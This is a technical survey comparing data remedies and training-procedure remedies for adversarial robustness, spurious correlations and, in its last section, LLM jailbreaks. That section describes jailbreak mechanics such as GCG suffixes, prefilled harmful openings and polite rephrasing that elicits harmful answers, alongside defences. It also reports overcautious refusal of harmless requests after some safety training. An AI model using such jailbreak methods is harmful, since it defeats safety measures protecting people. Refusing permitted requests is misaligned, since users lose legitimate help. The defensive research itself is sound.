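Early stopping gives up the later part of training, when the network is still improving on attacked training images. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, looked for a way to keep training without overfitting. They noticed that the loss on attacked images became sharper in the weights as overfitting set in. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), keeps it flat by solving

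$$\min_w\max_{v}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L(w+v;\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i),\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|\ \text{for each layer } l.$$

Each AWP update attacks the batch with ten steps of PGD and then applies SAM to the attacked images, but limits the weight change to a fraction $\gamma$ of each layer's norm, typically 0.005. AWP adds only about 8% to the training time, because the attack already takes ten gradient computations. On CIFAR-100, it raised robust accuracy from 27.2% to 30.7% at the best checkpoint and from 20.8% to 30.3% at the end of training.

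AWP thus removed almost all of the late decline, and *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes AWP's benefit mainly to this. The same paper found that large weight perturbations reduce robustness, probably because the network uses up capacity resisting them. Wu and colleagues found that random weight perturbations, which DAMP uses against corruptions, gave almost no benefit here when they were up to 30% of each layer's norm, and reduced robustness at 60% and above.

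Additional images also flatten the loss, even when nothing in the training procedure aims at flatness. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* measured how much the loss on attacked images rises when the weights are randomly changed. The average rise was 1.21 for plain adversarial training, 0.35 with AWP and 0.32 with additional unlabelled images. This suggests that AWP and additional images have partly the same effect. A flat loss doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy, though. With Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat regions, the average rise was 0.28, but robust accuracy at the end of training was 41.4%, compared with 51.1% with unlabelled images.

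### Why augmentation needed weight averaging

Weight averaging is another cheap change to the procedure. Training proceeds as usual, but after each update the program also computes

$$\bar w\leftarrow\tau\,\bar w+(1-\tau)\,w$$

and uses $\bar w$ for testing. With $\tau=0.999$, the average covers roughly the last thousand updates.

*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) combined weight averaging with stronger augmentation. Three earlier papers, including ones by Rice and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, had found that augmentation beyond crops and flips did not improve on early stopping. CutMix worked best of the methods tried here. It replaces a patch of one image with a patch of another. The study tested a WideResNet-28-10 (28 layers, ten times the usual width) against an attack slightly stronger than AutoAttack.

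Without averaging, the network scored 53.7% with random crops and about 52.5% with CutMix, so CutMix seemed useless. With averaging, it scored 54.4% with random crops and 57.5% with CutMix. The gain from CutMix held for all six architectures tested and ranged from 1.8 to 3.6 points. The largest network, WideResNet-70-16, reached 60.07%, which was 2.87 points above the previous best of 57.20% without external data.

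To see why, suppose three networks each classify two of three images correctly, with a margin of 2 when right and $-1$ when wrong, and each misclassifies a different image. Averaging their outputs gives a margin of 1 on every image, so the ensemble makes no mistakes. Averaging the weights of successive snapshots from one run has nearly the same effect if the outputs change almost linearly between those weights.

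Averaging snapshots works only if they are about equally good and make different mistakes. With random crops, robust overfitting makes the later snapshots worse, so including many of them makes the average worse. With CutMix, robust accuracy stays level after the learning rate drops, but individual predictions keep changing. Rebuffi and colleagues tested three snapshots of a network on 10,000 images and found that each made, on average, 888 errors that neither of the others made.

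Two further results support this account. The best $\tau$ with random crops was 0.9925, which averages over little more than one epoch, whereas with CutMix a longer average was always better. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained CutMix networks gave 56.35%, 3.82 points better than one alone.

The result without any augmentation, not even crops, fits this explanation less well. Averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.3% to 49.7%, a larger gain than with CutMix, although overfitting should be worst without augmentation. Averaging probably also smooths out noise in the weights before overfitting begins, in which case the snapshots' equal quality is only part of the explanation.

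### Unlabelled and generated images

Carmon and colleagues (2019) introduced one of the first successful ways to use unlabelled images in adversarial training. An ordinary classifier trained on the labelled images assigns labels to the new ones, and adversarial training then uses both sets. Researchers typically added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection since withdrawn because it contained offensive images. When Rebuffi and colleagues added these images in their experiments, robust overfitting disappeared. This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robustness needs more samples than clean accuracy does.

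Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced real unlabelled photographs with synthetic images. They trained a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, on the CIFAR-10 training set alone. They then labelled a million of its images with an ordinary classifier and added them to the original data for adversarial training. This raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 from 57.14% to 63.58%. With 100 million images and five times as much training, it reached 66.10%, slightly above the 65.87% that the same architecture had reached with real photographs.

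Gowal and colleagues argue that useful samples must be realistic and different from the training images. For each mixup image, they looked for the most similar image among the training set, the test set and the other mixup images. It was a training image 90% of the time. For the diffusion model's images, the most similar image was a training image 29% of the time and a test image equally often. Even very blurry samples, a million draws from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the pixels of each class, raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. On ImageNet, the diffusion images added only 0.86 points.

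In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a newer generator and varied the number of generated images while keeping the number of training updates fixed. Generated images made up most of each batch. On WideResNet-28-10, 100,000 generated images reduced robust overfitting and 500,000 eliminated it. The benefit then levelled off, with robust accuracy rising only from 63.35% at 1 million images to 64.53% at 50 million.

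Larger sets of images are more valuable when training is longer, and they let the optimiser make use of more computation. With 20 million generated images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated images, extending it from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%. Wang and colleagues' largest run, on WideResNet-70-16 with 50 million images, reached 70.69% robust and 93.25% clean accuracy.

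Generated images also made CutMix unnecessary. Using a million of them, Wang and colleagues measured 62.81% with CutMix and 63.35% with ordinary crops and flips, although they used weight averaging throughout. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which used the older generator, reported a best score of 64.20% with augmented and generated images combined, and 63.58% with generated images alone.

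Generated images make it harder to separate the effect of data from that of optimisation. They improve adversarial training but add no information to the 50,000 originals, so a better procedure might achieve the same gain without them. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) takes a step in this direction by training the classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model. This consistently improved adversarial training, but the paper presents it as an addition to generated images, not a replacement.

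### Gains side by side

From several of these studies, we can compare a procedure change, extra samples and both together. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. WRN stands for WideResNet.

| Study and network | Procedure change | Extra samples | Neither | Procedure only | Samples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, ResNet-18 | Early stopping | Unlabelled photographs | 37.2 | 45.4 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
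| Wang and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | Early stopping | 1 million generated images | 45.3 | 54.4 | 63.5 | 63.4 |
| Wu and colleagues, WRN-34-10 without and WRN-28-10 with extra samples | AWP | Unlabelled photographs | 53.1 | 56.2 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | Weight averaging | CutMix images | 53.7 | 54.4 | 52.5 | 57.5 |

In the first three rows, the procedure change gives 48% to 59% of the gain from extra samples. The two gains overlap heavily, since early stopping adds nothing once extra samples are used, and AWP adds half a point instead of three. Procedure changes and extra samples both seem to work largely by preventing robust overfitting, but extra samples help more.

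The percentages depend on the baseline. In the first two rows, "neither" means a network that trained for too long, which nobody would use. Against an early-stopped network, unlabelled photographs still add 5.7 points and generated images add 9.0. AWP and weight averaging added 1.0 and 1.6 points to the same early-stopped ResNet-18, although those figures come from only 1,000 test images.

The second row is the cleanest comparison because both networks had the same number of updates. The third slightly understates the value of the photographs, since the network trained on them was the smaller one. In the last row, neither change helps much alone and almost the whole gain comes from combining them, so it makes no sense to divide those 3.8 points between data and optimisation.

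### Returns to more data

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far additional images could take adversarial training. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula to the results. With $N$ for the number of parameters and $D$ for the number of training images, the test loss is approximately

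$$\mathcal L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

Here $F$ is the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the distribution of generated images is from that of real ones. It is zero for a perfect generator and was 1.65 for the best one in the study. The loss $\mathcal L$ is the TRADES loss under a 40-step PGD attack. The fitted line $1.2575-0.7496\,\mathcal L$ converts this loss to robust accuracy and gives figures about one point higher than AutoAttack does.

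Because the exponent of $D$ is small, returns diminish quickly. Halving the second term takes about 20 times as many images. With the best generator and a network the size of WideResNet-70-16, the formula gives 65.1% with 10 million images, 70.8% with 100 million and 74.1% with a billion. Even with unlimited images, it gives only about 79%, because the other two terms remain.

These gains reflect both more data and more updates. Each image was used about once in training, so ten times as many images also meant ten times as many updates. Wang and colleagues' results at a fixed training length suggest that, beyond the first million images, much of the gain depends on the additional updates.

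According to the formula, when more computation is available, it is best to increase the size of the network and the number of images at about the same rate. Wang and colleagues had used too large a network for their number of images. With the same computation, a network with 79 million parameters instead of their 267 million reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.9 points higher. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a WideResNet-94-16 on the original photographs mixed with 300 million different synthetic images, some used more than once. It reached 73.71%, a record in 2024.

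With a perfect generator, unlimited images and an unlimited network, only the constant 0.48 remains, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. With the best generator in the study, the limit is about 84%. These limits are far outside the range of the experiments, so they are much less certain than the predictions for slightly larger networks.

The limit may partly reflect a fault in the test. Three members of the research team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified. On average, their accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions. If they had classified all the other attacked images correctly, they would have scored 90.46% on the whole test. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like something else. Without those images, the network's robust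 accuracy would be 79.49%.

The match between the human score and the predicted limit could be a coincidence, since there were only three participants and the attacks targeted one network. But the invalid images do show that an attack within the 8/255 budget can change an image's correct label, although adversarial training assumes that it can't. Bartoldson and colleagues give an example in which the weaker attack used during training turned a horse into something people might take for a dog. Some of the attacked images that networks learn from may therefore have the wrong label.

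## When a model relies on a misleading cue, is it better to rebalance the data or change the objective?

Adversarial training protects a model against input changes up to a fixed size. Changes in a misleading cue have no such limit, because the background of a photograph can change from forest to ocean while the label stays the same. Remedies for misleading cues therefore change how much weight each kind of training sample gets.

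Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the standard test dataset, Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto land or water, so that 95% of the training images of each kind of bird have the matching background.

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
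| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A ResNet-50 with ordinary training averaged 97.3% accuracy on new images, with the four groups weighted by their share of the training set, but its accuracy on the group where it did worst was 60.0%.

### The remedies

Subsampling keeps 56 images from each group and discards the other 95% of the training set. Oversampling draws from the four groups equally often, so each waterbird on land appears about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. A third data remedy adds counterfactual copies, such as the same waterbird pasted onto a forest. Only the counterfactual copies are extra samples, since subsampling removes images and oversampling repeats them.

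The simplest procedure change multiplies each sample's loss by a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. On average, this gives the same gradient as oversampling. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_w \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L(w; x_i, y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of samples in group $g$. The algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$ and repeats four steps.

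1. Estimate the average loss $\ell_g$ of each group.
2. Multiply each $q_g$ by $e^{\nu \ell_g}$, where $\nu$ is a step size.
3. Divide the $q_g$ by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network with the gradient of $\sum_g q_g \ell_g$.

Suppose four groups start with equal weights, one group's loss stays 1 higher than the others', and $\nu = 0.1$. After ten steps, that group's weight has risen from 0.25 to 0.48 because its loss is higher, regardless of its size.

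If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, some fixed set of loss weights gives the same solution as group DRO. This can fail for neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two samples in which the best compromise has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed loss weights results in a worst-case loss of 1.0.

### Same expected loss, different classifier

Loss weights can stop working when a network is able to fit all its training data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs the proportion of images classified as dogs showed no clear relation to the weights. Removing training images of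 one class did have a lasting effect.

The reason lies in the shape of the loss. For a linear classifier, let $m = y\,(w\cdot x)$ be the margin on a sample. When $m$ is large, the cross-entropy loss is about $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by a weight $c$ gives

$$c\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln c)} .$$

An increase of about 5.5 in that sample's margin is therefore enough to offset a weight of 256. If the classifier can separate the training data, longer training keeps increasing all the margins, so a fixed difference of 5.5 becomes small relative to them. The direction of $w$ approaches the maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given length of $w$. The sample weights don't affect that solution, which depends on where the samples are.

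Five samples are enough to show the effect on a misleading cue. Each has a core feature equal to its label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The cue equals $2y$ in four samples and $-2y$ in the fifth. Each sample also has a private feature of size 4 that is zero in every other sample. All these private features are zero in new samples, so the classifier correctly classifies a new sample with the reversed cue only if its weight on the cue is less than half its weight on the core feature.

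| Training | Cue weight divided by core weight | New sample with reversed cue |
|---|---|---|
| One step, equal loss weights | 1.2 | wrong |
| One step, fifth sample weighted by 4 | 0 | right |
| Very long training, any positive loss weights | 0.67 | wrong |
| Very long training, three of the first four samples removed | 0 | right |

The maximum-margin solution has a weight of 1/5 on the core feature and 2/15 on the cue. It fits the fifth sample by putting a large weight on that sample's speck. Balanced loss weights prevent this at first, but the effect fades as training continues. With one sample of each kind, the cue no longer helps to fit the data, so the model doesn't use it even after very long training.

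Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied a noisier version of this model. A classifier that relies on a noisy core feature has to memorise many samples from every group, whereas one that relies on a clean but misleading cue has to memorise only the small groups. Training produces the classifier that has less to memorise. They proved that, in this setting, the worst-group error is at least two thirds when there are enough private features. The theorem requires the small groups to make up no more than one sample in 2,001, a far more extreme imbalance than in Waterbirds.

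Their experiments show the same pattern on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. With loss weights, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while large networks that fitted all the training data exceeded 60%. A large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the images had an error of 15.1%. The large networks had ample capacity and did better with fewer images, so the problem came from the proportions of the data combined with the optimiser's tendency towards certain solutions.

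*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explains why the effect of loss weights fades. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022), Zhai, Dan and colleagues extended the result to weights that change during training, including those of group DRO, as long as the weights settle at positive values. A penalty on the model's parameters changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to make the model fit the training data noticeably less well. Their theorems cover linear models and very wide networks trained for a long time, so they do not rule out a benefit from stopping early. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect fades.

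Changing the loss can also preserve the effect of the weights. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes a loss that falls with the margin $m$ like $1/m^\alpha$ instead of $e^{-m}$. Multiplying this loss by $c$ is equivalent to dividing the margin by $c^{1/\alpha}$, a factor that does not become negligible as margins grow.

### Noise from large weights

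Oversampling and loss weights can also behave differently during training, even though their expected gradients are the same. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, consider a one-parameter loss with two minima. The better minimum belongs to a group that makes up 60% of the population but only 10% of the samples, so reweighting gives each of its samples a weight of 6.

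Near that minimum, only this group's samples move the parameter, and each has a gradient equal to the distance from the minimum. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a loss weight of 6, one such sample moves the parameter by three times that distance, so it ends up twice as far away on the other side. This happens in one step out of ten, so the expected squared distance grows by a factor of $0.9 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.3$ per step, and training leaves the better minimum. With resampling, the group appears in six steps out of ten and each appearance halves the distance. The expected squared distance is then multiplied by $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.55$ per step, so training stays at the better minimum.

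A learning rate below one third would remove the instability in this example. But in a second example, An and colleagues found that the noise from large weights could push training to the worse minimum even at a rate of 0.12. They also trained a small network to predict which bank customers would take out a deposit, where one class was about eight times as common as the other. The network ranked a random customer who took out a deposit above a random one who did not with probability 0.952 with oversampling, 0.931 with loss weights and 0.928 with neither.

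Oversampling avoids the noise from large weights, but repeating a sample does not change the maximum-margin solution. Subsampling also avoids the noise and can change the solution, but it discards data.

### Group DRO needs strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues' experiments show how much group DRO's results depend on preventing a perfect fit to the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50. The strong penalty on squared weights was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one, and early stopping meant training for one epoch.

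| Regularisation | Waterbirds, ordinary loss | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary loss | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

With standard regularisation, both objectives reached almost 100% training accuracy on the worst group. The models therefore generalised poorly from the small groups, and a worst-group objective has little to correct once every group's training loss is near zero. The worst-group objective still gained 17 points on Waterbirds, which shows that the theory of Zhai and colleagues does not describe real networks exactly.

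With the ordinary loss, regularisation alone lowered worst-group accuracy. When a network can't fit every example, the average loss is lowest if the errors fall on the smallest group. Group DRO prevents this. Sagawa and colleagues also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant and $n_g$ is the group's size, to allow for greater overfitting in small groups. This raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but reduced its average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

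After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with the ordinary loss, 88.0% with balanced groups and 91.4% with group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues call the balanced-group method upweighting, but they implemented it by drawing from each group equally often, which we call oversampling.

### Simple balancing, carefully tuned

Group DRO's advantage shrinks when every method is tuned equally thoroughly. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on held-out data. They added two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and the cue is a negation such as "never". In CivilComments, it detects toxic comments, and the cue is the mention of a group such as women or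 Muslims. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Oversampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

The most surprising result is in the first row, where ordinary training scored 85.5% on Waterbirds, almost 22 points more than in the search by Sagawa and colleagues, which covered far fewer settings. Much of the apparent benefit of a special objective on this dataset may therefore come from tuning the learning rate, weight penalty and stopping point for the worst group.

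Group DRO has a clear advantage over balancing only on MultiNLI. Few sentences in that dataset contain a negation, so the cue is useless for most of the data and the model has to learn other features anyway. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that in this case, balancing hurts more by discarding data than it helps by removing the cue.

Subsampling is the least sensitive to settings. Without early stopping or a strong weight penalty, average worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 1.5 points for subsampling, 12 for oversampling and 10.3 for group DRO, which fits the maximum-margin argument. Each epoch took 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 with group DRO. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a similar advantage for maximum-margin classifiers when the data have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common.

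The difficulty of the training images can matter as well as group proportions. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compares ways of choosing a subset of Waterbirds for training. A random subset gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, and one with a better mix of groups gave 63.7%. With that same mix, choosing easy images gave 64.0% and choosing difficult ones gave 52.2%.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learnt to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by training a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had the matching background. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, about the same as for a network trained on balanced data.

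They therefore trained the network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with one trained on held-out data with equal numbers from each group, keeping the other layers fixed. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. On the first two datasets, the low accuracy evidently came mostly from how the original last layer weighted the features, not from the features themselves.

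Retraining the last layer on balanced images is a data remedy applied to a small part of the network. The images come from a validation set that other methods use only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training images instead worked much less well. When a network has memorised its training images, retraining on them does little to make a new last layer rely on the bird rather than the background.

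The features are not always good enough for last-layer retraining to work. In one test, a digit appeared alongside a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit always matched the label in training. Retraining the last layer did not then enable the network to identify the vehicle with high accuracy. ImageNet networks also tend to judge objects by texture rather than shape. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised the proportion of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that the method can improve results for the worst group but remains susceptible to misleading cues.

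Last-layer retraining is still a strong benchmark. *SAGE* (2026), which generates images for under-represented groups, lists last-layer retraining's 92.9% as the best Waterbirds result among methods that use group labels in both training and validation. A change to the training procedure can also act on the last layer. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) transforms a network's features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then trains a linear classifier on them.

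### Missing labels and missing groups

All these ways of balancing groups require labelling the cue in each image. Just Train Twice, a well-known alternative, trains a first network briefly, then trains a second network with the images the first got wrong repeated, on the assumption that the cue misleads in most of them. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, it averaged 74.1% over the four datasets, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training and 76.2% for balancing the classes.

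Even these methods used group labels to choose their settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), whose own method infers the groups, sorts the methods it compares by whether they need group labels for training, for validation only, or not at all. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also reports which labels each method uses.

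The problem is harder when the cue never misleads in the training set, because there are no counterexamples to oversample or to weight more heavily in the loss. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.2% with the two small groups and 27.6% without them, and that nearly all the other existing methods failed too. Counterfactual copies can supply the missing combinations, because a program can paste a waterbird onto a forest even if no photograph shows one there. But someone first has to suspect that the model relies on the background, and a cue such as gender in a portrait is much harder to swap.

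## Does either approach suffice for language models?

A program can reword a prompt more easily than it can change a person's gender in a portrait, so extra samples for language models are easy to make, but it is harder to know which ones to make. Typing errors and changes of wording can alter an answer that should stay the same. Jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, draw out answers to harmful requests that the model refuses when asked plainly. Fine-tuning a model (training it further) can also weaken its refusals, even if the data is harmless. The results for Muon on misspelt text and for SAM on film reviews concern ordinary changes of wording, but most research comparing remedies concerns refusals.

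### Why pixel budgets do not carry over to text

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but cannot move a token slightly towards another one, so PGD's gradient steps do not produce valid text. The attacker has to search instead, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ different strings of 20 tokens.

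This means adversarial training takes a lot of compute. R2D2, an early method that worked, trains on strings found by GCG, an automated search for text to add to a prompt. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) reports that each attack in R2D2 takes 2,570 passes through the model, while PGD with ten steps takes 20, counting forward and backward passes separately.

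Text also has no natural measure of a small change. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while a polite rewording can replace most of the words and keep the meaning. A limit on the number of changed tokens would therefore allow some edits that should change the answer and exclude many that should leave it the same.

Extra samples can even create a new sensitivity to wording. Most harmful requests in the usual training sets are commands, and the R2D2 model partly learnt to refuse commands themselves. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely, and that polite phrasing also got it to answer harmful requests. They noticed the same problem in their own models.

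### Refusals that depend on the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that many jailbreaks work because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. They tested Llama-2-7B before its safety training on 330 harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to 68.6%, but to only 2.1% when they started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore appear safe after learning only to open with an apology.

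To see why training accepts this shortcut, write $\pi_w(h\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $w$ gives the harmful response $h$ to the request $x$. Splitting off the first token gives

$$\pi_w(h\mid x)=\pi_w(h_1\mid x)\;\pi_w(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

If a model is very unlikely to start a harmful response, it is also very unlikely to produce a complete one, even if it would probably continue once it had started. Ordinary safety data do not correct this tendency to continue. People rarely write examples in which a refusal starts in the middle of a harmful answer, and a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces such examples during reinforcement learning.

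Qi and colleagues therefore wrote the missing cases. A recovery example consists of a harmful request, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful response, and then a refusal $r$. They fine-tuned the finished chat model on

$$\min_w\;0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_w(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_w(y'\mid x')\big].$$

Half the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless requests $x'$ with the original model's answers $y'$ to preserve its helpfulness. The safety data came from only 256 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

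| Attack | Original model | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Response starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Response starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Many samples with varied settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The model's win rate against a fixed reference model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5% in a standard comparison of helpfulness. Robustness improved most against the attack that the examples imitate, while GCG still succeeded half as often as before. The original model was not fine-tuned further, so some of the improvement may come from more safety training in general. Additional safety training alone is unlikely to explain the first two rows, because training on ordinary refusals does not teach a model to recover from a bad start.

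Changing the training procedure may achieve part of the same effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Staged training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard preference training, and 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 of the response.

### Matching outputs or matching activations

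Developers can train a model to respond to a prompt containing a jailbreak as it would to the same prompt without it, so they don't have to write a correct response for every jailbreak. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. Both start from a clean prompt that the model handles well and a wrapped version of it, which adds jailbreak text or a user's mistaken opinion.

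The first method, bias-augmented consistency training, records the model's response to the clean prompt and trains it to give that response to the wrapped one. The second, activation consistency training, uses no responses. It penalises differences in the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while reading the prompt:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(t,l)\in S}\big\|a_{t,l}(\text{wrapped})-a^{0}_{t,l}(\text{clean})\big\|^2 .$$

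Here $a_{t,l}$ is the activation vector at token $t$ and layer $l$, $a^0$ is the fixed activation from the original model, and $S$ covers every layer at the shared tokens at the end of both prompts. Like the consistency term in AugMix, this penalty changes the loss but still needs the transformed inputs. The comparison therefore shows how best to use extra samples but doesn't test whether a penalty can replace them.

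An initial experiment suggested that activations were a good target. When Irpan and colleagues copied the clean prompt's activations into a small model as it read the wrapped prompt, the share of questions on which it resisted the user's wrong suggestion rose from 49% to 86%. Training was less effective than copying, and activation matching and output matching worked about equally well on these questions. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, resistance rose from 67.8% to 80.1% with activation matching and to 79.5% with output matching.

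The results for jailbreaks were quite different. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on one test set and, on another, the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

| Model | Attacks, before | Attacks, activations | Attacks, outputs | Harmless, before | Harmless, activations | Harmless, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
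| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 | 98.1 | 95.2 | 73.1 |

Output matching protected every model much better than activation matching did, but it made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. Activation matching had little effect on harmless requests, but most attacks on the two newer models still succeeded. The harmless test had only about a hundred prompts, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

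The methods seem to change the model in different ways. In a smaller Gemma model, output matching moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, and activation matching barely reduced the loss on outputs. Using both on Gemini gave no improvement over output matching alone, possibly because the activation penalty had a very small weight.

Irpan and colleagues expect that adding suitable training data would correct the excessive refusals. They say it is standard practice to include harmless requests that look harmful. This would use one set of extra samples to correct a side effect of another. They also consider output matching easier to use in production because it does not need access to activations.

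### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Adversarial training becomes much cheaper if the attacker doesn't have to produce real text. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding, and embeddings can change by small amounts. Xhonneux and colleagues add a perturbation $\delta_i$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ to the embedding of each token in a harmful prompt. Ten steps of PGD choose the perturbations that make a particular harmful response $\hat y$ most likely. Training then minimises

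$$-\log\pi_w(y\mid E(x)+\delta)+\log\pi_w(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta),$$

where $E(x)$ contains the prompt's embeddings and $y$ is a refusal. The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful response less likely. One version, CAT, adds ordinary conversations to preserve helpfulness. Another, CAPO, dispenses with them by measuring both probabilities relative to the original model's.

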